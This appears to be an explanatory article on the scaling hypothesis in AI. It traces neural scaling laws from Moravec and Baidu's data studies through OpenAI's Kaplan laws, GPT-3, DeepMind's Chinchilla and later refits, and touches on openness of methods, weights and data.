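# The scaling hypothesis and the decline of openness at frontier AI labs

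## What the scaling hypothesis claims and where it came from

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks keep becoming more capable as model size, data and compute grow. It began as a minority opinion in artificial intelligence research. During the 2020s it became the working assumption of the frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of their time. Over the same years those labs grew more secretive about how they build their models. Whether belief in scaling was connected to this secrecy depends partly on what its proponents thought they knew, because the word "scaling" covers several different beliefs.

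### Basic terms

A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters, and their trained values are called weights. Anyone with the weights and the code can run the model. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. Researchers often measure it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 3 × 10^23 operations.

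Loss measures how badly the model predicts. Suppose a text begins "The capital of" and continues "Peru is Lima". The model gives "Peru" a probability of 0.02, then "is" 0.8, then "Lima" 0.5. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 3.91, 0.22 and 0.69, and the average is 1.61. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Here it is 5, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A better model that gives "Lima" 0.95 and the other two tokens the same probabilities as before has an average loss of 1.40 and a perplexity of about 4. Nobody could have predicted "Peru" with confidence, so some loss remains however good the model gets.

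### Three claims under one name

The most modest claim is that loss falls predictably with scale. Researchers state it as a scaling law, an equation such as L = αC^(−β), where L is the part of the loss that training can remove, C is compute, and α and β are constants fitted to results from smaller models. It would count against the claim if larger models persistently had higher loss than the equation predicts. But bad tuning can also raise a large model's loss above the prediction, so supporters of the claim can attribute the result to tuning.

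A bolder claim is that a model's useful abilities improve as its loss falls. Researchers test these abilities with downstream tasks, such as answering questions, translating and writing code. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance averaged over many tasks rises smoothly, while single tasks may improve, plateau or degrade. Tasks that plateau or degrade while loss keeps falling count against this claim. When they tried to predict accuracy on 66 tasks with the usual S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, the predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, even when they used the true loss. So the claim holds up better for average performance than for any particular ability.

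The boldest claim is that scaling up roughly present methods is enough to reach human-level intelligence. This is hard to refute, because after a disappointing result a proponent can always say that another tenfold increase in scale is needed. The claim would be less plausible if abilities stayed flat over several tenfold increases, or if the large gains came only with new training methods. However, "roughly present methods" is vague, so people will disagree about which methods count as new.

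Each claim can be true even if the bolder ones are false. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* lists continued falls in loss as only the first step in the enthusiast's argument from GPT to human-level AI. Its author expected larger models to produce more text that sounded like reasoning, but did not expect them to be "smart" in any way that GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, was not.

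### Hardware, data and compute

The oldest strand is an argument about hardware. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought AI programs did poorly largely because they ran on computers that were far too weak. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates how much computing power would be enough. The retina performs about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec concluded from the falling price of computing that machines that powerful would be cheap in the 2020s.

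Moravec's estimate is uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recounted that it had grown a hundredfold since the 1970s, with the last factor of ten coming from a switch between counting neurons and comparing volumes. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's best point against this was that hardly anyone had tried AI research on more powerful machines. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second throughout. He did not claim that any one algorithm would turn hardware into intelligence.

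Nearly twenty years later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu measured how error changes with the amount of training data. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they divided training sets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best-fitting model at each size. The work used roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four domains, error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data reduced the error by the same fraction.

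That fraction was small. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the team generally found values between −0.07 and −0.35, with those for language closest to zero. For models that predict whole words, the exponent was about −0.066, so doubling the data lowers the loss by 4.4%, and halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data. For image classification, the exponent for the main error measure was −0.309, so halving the error takes about nine times as much data. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended the work by projecting such curves forward, and accordingly found that language needed the most extra data.

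The most important result for the scaling hypothesis is that when Hestness and colleagues swapped one network design for another, the curve moved up or down but its slope stayed the same. This suggests that a better design brings a one-off gain, while more data keeps improving results. They compared only a handful of designs, on datasets that are tiny by later standards, so the result was a strong hint, not proof. They also expected the power law to fail at both extremes, because a model with very little data can only guess, and one with a great deal should reach a level of error that no amount of training removes. They saw that floor in toy problems but never reached it in a real one. Some of their larger models had more error than the curve predicted, which the team attributed to poor tuning. More tuning usually closed much of the gap. The loophole in the loss claim is therefore real, since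 a miss can be blamed on tuning, but that explanation is sometimes correct.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) then treated data and model size together. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI added compute in the first scaling laws for large language models.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a more than 300,000-fold rise. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold rise. Better chips explain part of the increase, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The analysis recorded the compute used for selected well-known results, but did not test its statement that within many domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance".

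The "AI and Compute" trend turned out to be a poor forecast. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. A pause in spending on compute is not evidence against the scaling hypothesis, which concerns the results of spending more.

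Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gave the idea its best-known slogan. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries tasks and is rewarded for success), argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built in what they knew about the subject. That helped for a while and then stalled, and a general method using far more computation overtook it. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. Four successes chosen in hindsight don't establish a law, and Sutton offered no equation and no count of failures. His thesis is also weaker than later quotations make it sound. He held that general methods win in the long run, which leaves open whether the general methods of 2019 were the right ones.

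### Branwen's essay

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave the fullest early statement of the hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen defined a strong version of the hypothesis. Under this version, once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

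Branwen argues that scale can lead networks to learn general procedures, even though a larger network has more room to memorise. In this account, a big network contains a vast number of smaller sub-models. Many of them fit the training data in some accidental way, but their accidents differ and average out, which leaves a bias toward simple solutions. Early in training, the simple solutions are memorised fragments and surface patterns, and a small network trained on little data does not progress beyond them. More data can make a general procedure the simpler solution. For example, a table of a few thousand sums takes up less room in a network than a general procedure for addition, but text from across the internet contains far more sums than any table can hold. At some point the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them, and training favours it.

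He also argued that most of what people call reasoning lies in the last fractions of a bit per character that separate a good model from a person. By his illustrative figures, a model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character, learning letter frequencies reduces this to about 5, and learning spelling reduces it to 3 or 4. Later gains are much smaller. A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she", yet any reader notices the difference at once. He put human performance at around 0.7 bits.

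Branwen presented the sub-model story as his guess in a heavily debated area. He also acknowledged a gap in the argument about the last bits, which concerns what a model with human-level loss would have to be able to do, not whether training would produce one. Training might take more text than exists, or the networks might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 swayed him because it stayed on the forecast curve when he had suspected that the curves were already bending. He probably overestimated the improvement, however. He estimated that loss fell by about half from GPT-2 to GPT-3, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have taken the first figure in base-2 logarithms and the second from an OpenAI formula in natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the drop is about a quarter. As far as he knew, no one had predicted which abilities would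 appear at which model size.

Branwen thought few labs believed this. He thought Google Brain was too focused on products, and that DeepMind held what he called the weak scaling hypothesis, in which researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, using the brain as a guide, and compute mainly helps with the search. OpenAI had fewer staff and less secure funding than DeepMind, so it had more reason to gamble. This was an outsider's reading, based on public remarks and on what the labs had built. What they had built is the better evidence. Five months after GPT-3, no other organisation had announced a comparable model even a tenth of its size.

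A survey from two years later fits his picture of the wider field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) found that a large majority of language-processing researchers rejected the idea that scaling up current methods could solve "practically any important problem" in their field, and that they overestimated how many colleagues accepted it. The question is close to the boldest of the three claims, so the answers are weak evidence of how many doubted that loss would keep falling. By May 2022, however, two large labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, were making scaling a priority, as Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*.

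### Three kinds of openness

In 2020 Branwen argued that competitors could copy OpenAI's work fairly easily if they wished, but lacked the conviction to do it. If so, publishing a scaling curve gave them something valuable. But a lab can publish its curves while withholding much else, and "open" may refer to its methods, its weights or its training data.

Published methods let an outsider rebuild a model and check the claims made for it. Hestness and colleagues began by reproducing the best published systems with the settings given in earlier papers before varying the amount of data. OpenAI's compute trend also depended on published details. The paper on AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier at the start of OpenAI's chart, reported that training took five to six days on two graphics cards and named the type of card. OpenAI used this information to estimate the training compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days,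 and a direct count of operations from the published design gave 0.0054. The direct count was impossible where papers left out such details. Publishing the methods doesn't give outsiders the trained model, though, and they have to pay to repeat the training.

Released weights remove that expense. An outsider who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, look inside it, retrain it for a new purpose and keep using it after its maker withdraws it. An outsider who uses a company's online service gets only what the service returns. Hu and colleagues needed the probability a model gave to each of 256,000 tokens at many points during training. They could get these probabilities because other researchers had released the weights saved during 144 training runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 datasets.

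When a lab discloses its training data, outsiders can check whether a model was trained on the answers to a test. Without the data, a high score may reflect either ability or exposure to those answers. OpenAI dropped one standard language benchmark from its evaluation of GPT-3 because a large part of it was in the training data, which only someone with access to that data could have discovered. Hu and colleagues knew which dataset each run used, so they could set aside every run on one dataset and test whether their predictions held there, which they could not have done with released weights alone.

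## How the first language-model scaling laws were measured

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In it, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how a language model's loss depends on its number of parameters, its training data and its training compute. Their equations described the curve that GPT-3 would follow, and they included the fitted constants, so readers could forecast the loss of a model that nobody had trained yet. Later work revised some of their results, and the values below are those of 2020.

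### The measurements

The team worked mainly with transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predicts each token by weighing the tokens before it. They used text from WebText2, which contains 20.3 million web documents linked from Reddit posts that had reached a minimum score. It holds about 23 billion tokens, of which the team set aside 660 million to measure loss on text the models had not seen. They trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

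Those parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the table of numbers in which a model looks up each token of its vocabulary. In a small model, this table is much larger than the rest of the network. One network with two layers and a width of 128 (the number of values it uses to represent each token) had about 390,000 parameters outside the table and another 6.4 million in it, for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves when the team counted the table, but the curves merged into one when they left it out. Leaving it out was reasonable, though it later turned out to have distorted one of the paper's conclusions.

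The researchers measured the effect of model size by training networks of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. They measured the effect of data by training one network of about 700 million parameters on subsets of different sizes, stopping each run when the loss on unseen text no longer improved. To measure the effect of compute, they checked which model size had reached the lowest loss at each compute budget.

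They then plotted the results with both axes logarithmic. A power law L = (k/N)^a is a straight line on such a plot, because log L = a log k − a log N, and the exponent a is the steepness of the line. All three plots were very nearly straight. Other curves, such as logarithms, fitted visibly worse.

The team estimated compute with a formula that researchers still use, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or 3,646 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's own figure is 3,640.

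These are the three fitted laws, with C in petaflop/s-days. The last three columns follow from the exponents.

| What limits the model | Fitted law | Doubling multiplies loss by | Ten times as much multiplies loss by | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 0.95 | 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
| Data (D) | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 0.94 | 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
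| Compute (C) | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 0.97 | 0.89 | about 1 million times |

Each law applies only when the other two quantities are plentiful. With enough text, a model with 150 million parameters should reach a loss of 2.74, and one with 1.5 billion should reach 2.30. If the larger model gets too little text, much of that gain disappears. Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute has to be divided between a larger model and more training. The halving figures show how slowly loss falls, but they are not forecasts. Halving a loss of 2.30 would bring it to 1.15, and text may well be too unpredictable for any model to get that low.

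Varying a transformer's shape from deep and narrow to shallow and wide changed the loss by only a few percent when the number of parameters was held roughly fixed. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers and width of 1,600. The type of network did matter. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

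Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and general web text. As the models grew, their loss on these texts fell in parallel with their loss on pages linked from Reddit, with a roughly constant gap between the two. This suggests that larger models were not just getting better at predicting the kind of text Reddit users link to.

### Why slow returns could justify a large run

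Increasing compute tenfold reduces the loss by only about 11%, and some researchers took slow gains as a reason to stop scaling. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, quotes critics who made this argument using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Doubling model size had recently improved the best score by only 1.5%, and the critics concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the best score from 68% to 76% without seeing any worked examples of the task.

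The gain from scaling up was small, but the scaling laws made it predictable. A lab could cheaply train a set of small models, fit a line to their losses, and extend it to predict the loss of a far larger run. This is most valuable when a run is too expensive to repeat, because a lab that gets one attempt has good reason to prefer a modest, predictable gain to a larger but uncertain one. GPT-3's training was such a run. OpenAI had tried to remove the answers to standard tests from the training text, but a bug left some of them in, and training the model again would have cost too much.

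Kaplan and colleagues suggested that smooth improvement in loss could hide large changes in what a model can do, although they listed this as a question for further work. Brown and colleagues stated a similar reason for training GPT-3. Loss was falling smoothly with scale and correlated with performance on many tasks, so they wanted to test whether the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt might improve with scale as well. OpenAI, which soon sold access to GPT-3 through an online interface, may also have had commercial reasons for training it.

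### GPT-3 as the first large test

For GPT-3's compute budget of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the scaling law predicts a loss of (3.1 × 10^8 / 3,640)^0.050, or about 1.76. That is a perplexity of 5.8, compared with 10 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The prediction depends on a correction to the exponent of 0.050, which Kaplan and colleagues made because they had trained most of their models on about 524,000 tokens per update, wasting some compute. The uncorrected fit had an exponent of 0.057 and a different constant, and it predicts a loss of 1.61 for GPT-3. The team recommended the corrected law for forecasting, but the two fits to the same experiments differ by 0.15 at GPT-3's scale, so a modest error in the prediction would not have refuted the general idea.

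Brown and colleagues trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, added six tiny ones with as few as 100,000, and plotted loss against compute for all of them. This extended the earlier study's trend to about a hundred times more compute, and they found "only a slight (if any) departure" from a power law.

That verdict concerns the trend line. The level of GPT-3's loss is harder to compare with 1.76, partly because the test text was different. Brown and colleagues measured loss on a held-out part of GPT-3's own training mix, which included WebText2 among other sources. GPT-3 also processed 2,048 tokens at a time, while the earlier models processed 1,024, and tokens late in a passage are easier to predict because more text comes before them. Branwen's figure of 1.73 doesn't resolve the comparison, since it was probably not a measurement. It is fairer to compare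 the largest GPT-3 model with the smaller ones, since all were tested on the same text, and its loss falls very nearly on the line through theirs.

The smaller models are imperfect evidence for the compute law, though. OpenAI trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out was inefficiently much data. The small models' final losses are therefore higher than the lowest achievable with the same compute. Brown and colleagues avoided much of this problem by plotting loss throughout each run, because the best result for a given amount of compute can come from a larger model partway through training. But a model partway through training hasn't yet had the small improvement that comes from finer adjustments at the end.

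Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on the Penn Tree Bank, whose text predates the modern internet and so is unlikely to have been in the training data. Perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3, so the gain extended beyond the kind of text GPT-3 had trained on.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations would eventually contradict each other. In their most efficient training runs, the amount of data grew slowly as compute increased, so at some point the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed for that much text. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, but warned that the numerical values could be off by a factor of ten either way. They speculated that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, which was close enough to make an early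 breakdown less likely, but not to rule one out or show how far the compute law would hold.

### What later work revised

Of the OpenAI paper's findings, its advice on dividing compute between model size and data held up worst, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Much of the error came from leaving embedding parameters out of the count of model size. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small two-layer transformers and got results close to OpenAI's advice when they excluded the embeddings, and close to DeepMind's when they included them.

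The fitting method also makes the exponents look too small. Kaplan and colleagues knew that some loss must always remain, but they saw no sign of this floor in their results, so they fitted the total loss rather than just the part that training can remove. Suppose the floor is 1.5 and ten times the compute cuts the loss from 3.0 to 2.25. The removable part halves, from 1.5 to 0.75, which gives an exponent of 0.30. Because the total loss falls by only a quarter, fitting it gives an exponent of just 0.125.

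Barkeshli and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out the floor on six models from Pythia, a public series of language models. The omission nearly halved the exponent and made the error of the fit almost ten times as large. They did not refit OpenAI's 2020 data, but those fits also leave out the floor, so their exponents probably understate how fast the removable loss falls. In Barkeshli and colleagues' own small language models, fitted with a floor and with embeddings counted, the average exponents were 0.35 for model size and 0.51 for data. These larger exponents apply only to the loss above the floor, so they don't mean that total loss falls faster than OpenAI thought. If anything, a law without a floor predicts too low a loss when extended far enough.

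### Why loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and acknowledged that this made it hard to know when to trust them. Without a theory, a lab can judge only from past fits whether the trend will hold through the next hundredfold increase in scale.

One popular explanation is that the loss follows a power law because the data does. In English, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on, a pattern called Zipf's law. The facts and skills a model has to learn may follow a similar pattern. Suppose the model learns the most useful ones first, and the k-th reduces the loss in proportion to 1/k^1.1. After it has learned n of them, the loss from the rest follows a power law, roughly proportional to n^(−0.1), so learning ten times as many removes about a fifth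 of the remaining loss.

*Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) developed a version of this idea for kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. In its account, error falls more slowly when the data is more redundant. But the proof assumes that the patterns in the data decline in importance according to a power law, and the extension to transformers assumes the same of the network, so the paper doesn't explain where the power law comes from. Language models also learn their own ways of representing text during training, which a fixed measure of similarity cannot capture.

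Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws require a power law in the training data. They built a random graph, a network of 8,192 points joined at random by about 53,000 links, so each point had about 13 neighbours. They generated sequences by stepping repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step. These sequences don't follow anything like Zipf's law, because all the points have similar numbers of links. The influence of earlier steps also fades exponentially, much faster than a power law.

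The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. The squared error of the power-law fits was about 1/7 that of the best exponential fits for model size and 1/24 for the amount of data. Fitting better than one alternative is limited evidence for a power law, but the fits were nearly as good as those for real language. So power-law scaling does not seem to require a power law in the data itself.

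The exponents do depend on the training data. The team trained the same kind of network on text of increasing complexity. For text in which each word depended only on the one before, the size exponent was 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and to about 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer transformer and for real web text. The data exponent changed less, from 0.55 to 0.41.

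The training method may be part of the explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues note that small models often have enough parameters to represent a better solution than the one training finds. With perfect training at every size, the law for model size might disappear. The random-graph results also depended on a careful search for good training settings, and almost all the exponents changed with the range of results included in the fit.

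In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) returned to real text and tried to calculate the data exponent in advance. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and they found that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). A model can learn from a correlation only if it is larger than the chance fluctuations, which are about 1/√P in a dataset of P tokens. Setting the two equal gives the farthest distance the model can usefully look back, which grows as P^(1/(2β)).

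The next token is easier to predict when the model can use more of the previous tokens. The team found that the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its floor shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of previous tokens the model can use. Together, the two relations imply that the loss above the floor should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, the team measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. At that rate, ten times the data lets the model use context about 3.7 times further back and cuts the loss above the floor by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The team then trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text, and the loss fell at rates consistent with both predictions over most of the range. They had not adjusted the formula to fit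 those curves. But they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because there are too many possible passages to measure it by counting. Several kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than the network.

This derivation cannot explain the random-graph results. In those graphs, the next step depends only on the current point, so looking further back doesn't help, and the network improves by learning the probabilities of each step more accurately. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that in language, models learn such probabilities quickly but are slow to extend how far back they can use text. Both results can be right if power laws have more than one cause. The derivation covers only the effect of data, not of model size or compute, and it was tested on models that could use a few dozen previous tokens. It is unknown whether it holds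 for frontier models, which train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

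## Dividing compute between model size and data

A lab usually knows its training budget in advance, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the budget fixes the product of N and D but not the split between them. With 6 × 10^23 operations, a lab could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Researchers call the split with the lowest loss compute-optimal.

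Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to spend most of any increase in compute on making models larger. They estimated that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. By this estimate, a lab with a hundred times the compute should train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. Labs largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

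In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute (C^0.50). A hundred times the compute therefore calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. By this estimate, GPT-3 should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, more than ten times what it got.

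### Three estimates from 400 training runs

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. The team used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data.

One method was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest, and track the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the team picked the run with the lowest loss. The size of these models and the amount of text they had processed both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

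Another method was to hold compute fixed. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes at each, with less text for the larger ones. A model that is too small can't make full use of its text, and one that is too large is trained on too little, so plotting loss against size at each budget gives a U-shaped curve. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took the lowest point as the best size. This gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for text.

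Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor that gives every possible next token its true probability. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, and therefore for a limited number of steps. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink. Because the terms are added, the formula assumes that extra text lowers a small model's loss by as much as a large model's.

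The best split follows from the formula. A 1% increase in parameters shrinks the size term by about α%, and a 1% increase in text shrinks the text term by about β%. If one increase reduces the loss more than the other, the lab should move compute towards it, so the two reductions are equal at the optimum. With C = 6ND, the best model size then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.50 when α and β are equal. DeepMind's fitted values gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for text.

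### Gopher and Chinchilla

The three methods gave an optimal size of 40 billion to 70 billion parameters for a model trained with as much compute as Gopher. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The constants DeepMind published were slightly wrong, so it is better to calculate how much lower Chinchilla's loss should be with those from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI refitted the formula and found E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

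| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, from 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss slightly, but its extra training text lowers it by more. By the 6ND formula, Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher, although DeepMind counted the two budgets as equal. Using that much extra compute to train Gopher on more text would lower its predicted loss only to 1.99, so most of the gap between the two models comes from how they divide compute between model size and data.

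By the same formula, 1% more text would have lowered Gopher's predicted loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters. For Chinchilla, the two gains are almost identical. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.95, and a model with a better balance of size and data could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. These are extrapolations, since Gopher is over 17 times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula.

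Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on tests, despite a difference of only 0.03 in loss. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%.

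The comparison was imperfect. DeepMind also changed the training algorithm, the way it split text into tokens and the mix of sources. It had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Chinchilla also trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include passages from the tests. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this could inflate its results on text prediction in particular, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench.

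### Rebuilding the data from a figure

DeepMind published its conclusions but not the table of losses behind them. To check the formula, Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover the data from a figure in the paper. Each point represented one model, and its position showed size and compute while its colour showed loss. They converted the figure to a format that stores every shape's coordinates and colour as text, then used these to work out the size, compute and loss of each model.

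The team recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. The size axis had no tick marks, so they had to assume each label was centred on its value. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They dropped five runs with unusually high losses, all of them large models trained on very little text.

DeepMind's published constants fitted these data badly, and Besiroglu and colleagues found two reasons. The first was rounding. DeepMind's paper gave β as 0.28, but comments left in its source file showed 0.2849. Because D is so large, this rounding inflates the text term by about 13% for 100 billion tokens.

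The other problem was in the fitting, which used an optimiser, a program that adjusts the constants step by step until the errors stop shrinking. The DeepMind team averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have added them up, and the resulting numbers were so small that the optimiser stopped too early. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this after Epoch AI published its first version.

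Early stopping also explained an implausibly narrow confidence interval. To measure uncertainty, the DeepMind team had refitted the formula to 100 random samples of its runs, and reported that the exponent for size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. The optimiser had barely moved from its starting point each time, so the estimates were nearly identical. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have needed about 2,500 times its 240 runs, or some 600,000.

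The mistake affected the practical advice too. DeepMind's constants implied that a compute-optimal model needs about 70 tokens per parameter, while its other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The refitted formula also gives about 20, with an exponent for size of 0.51, so the three methods agree and the main result holds. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Google's work on PaLM 2 also found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. The Chinese lab DeepSeek found roughly the same, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the text was of higher quality.

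The replication was partly luck, since it depended on a figure that happened to store exact coordinates, comments nobody had deleted, and a DeepMind researcher willing to explain what had gone wrong. Anyone with the original losses could have refitted the formula directly, but outsiders still lack the data for at least 155 of the runs.

### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

DeepMind blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each update. Labs usually lower it gradually over a run, and the final small adjustments improve the loss. OpenAI had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models. A model measured after 10 billion tokens had gained almost none of that improvement, so short training runs seemed less effective than they could have been.

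This explanation was mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected the method one step at a time. The study used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. It started from OpenAI's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, because OpenAI's figure of 0.73 already included an adjustment for processing too many tokens per update.

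| Setup, with each change added to those above | Exponent for size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for size, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left this layer out of its counts, which understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore looked smaller than they were, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did.

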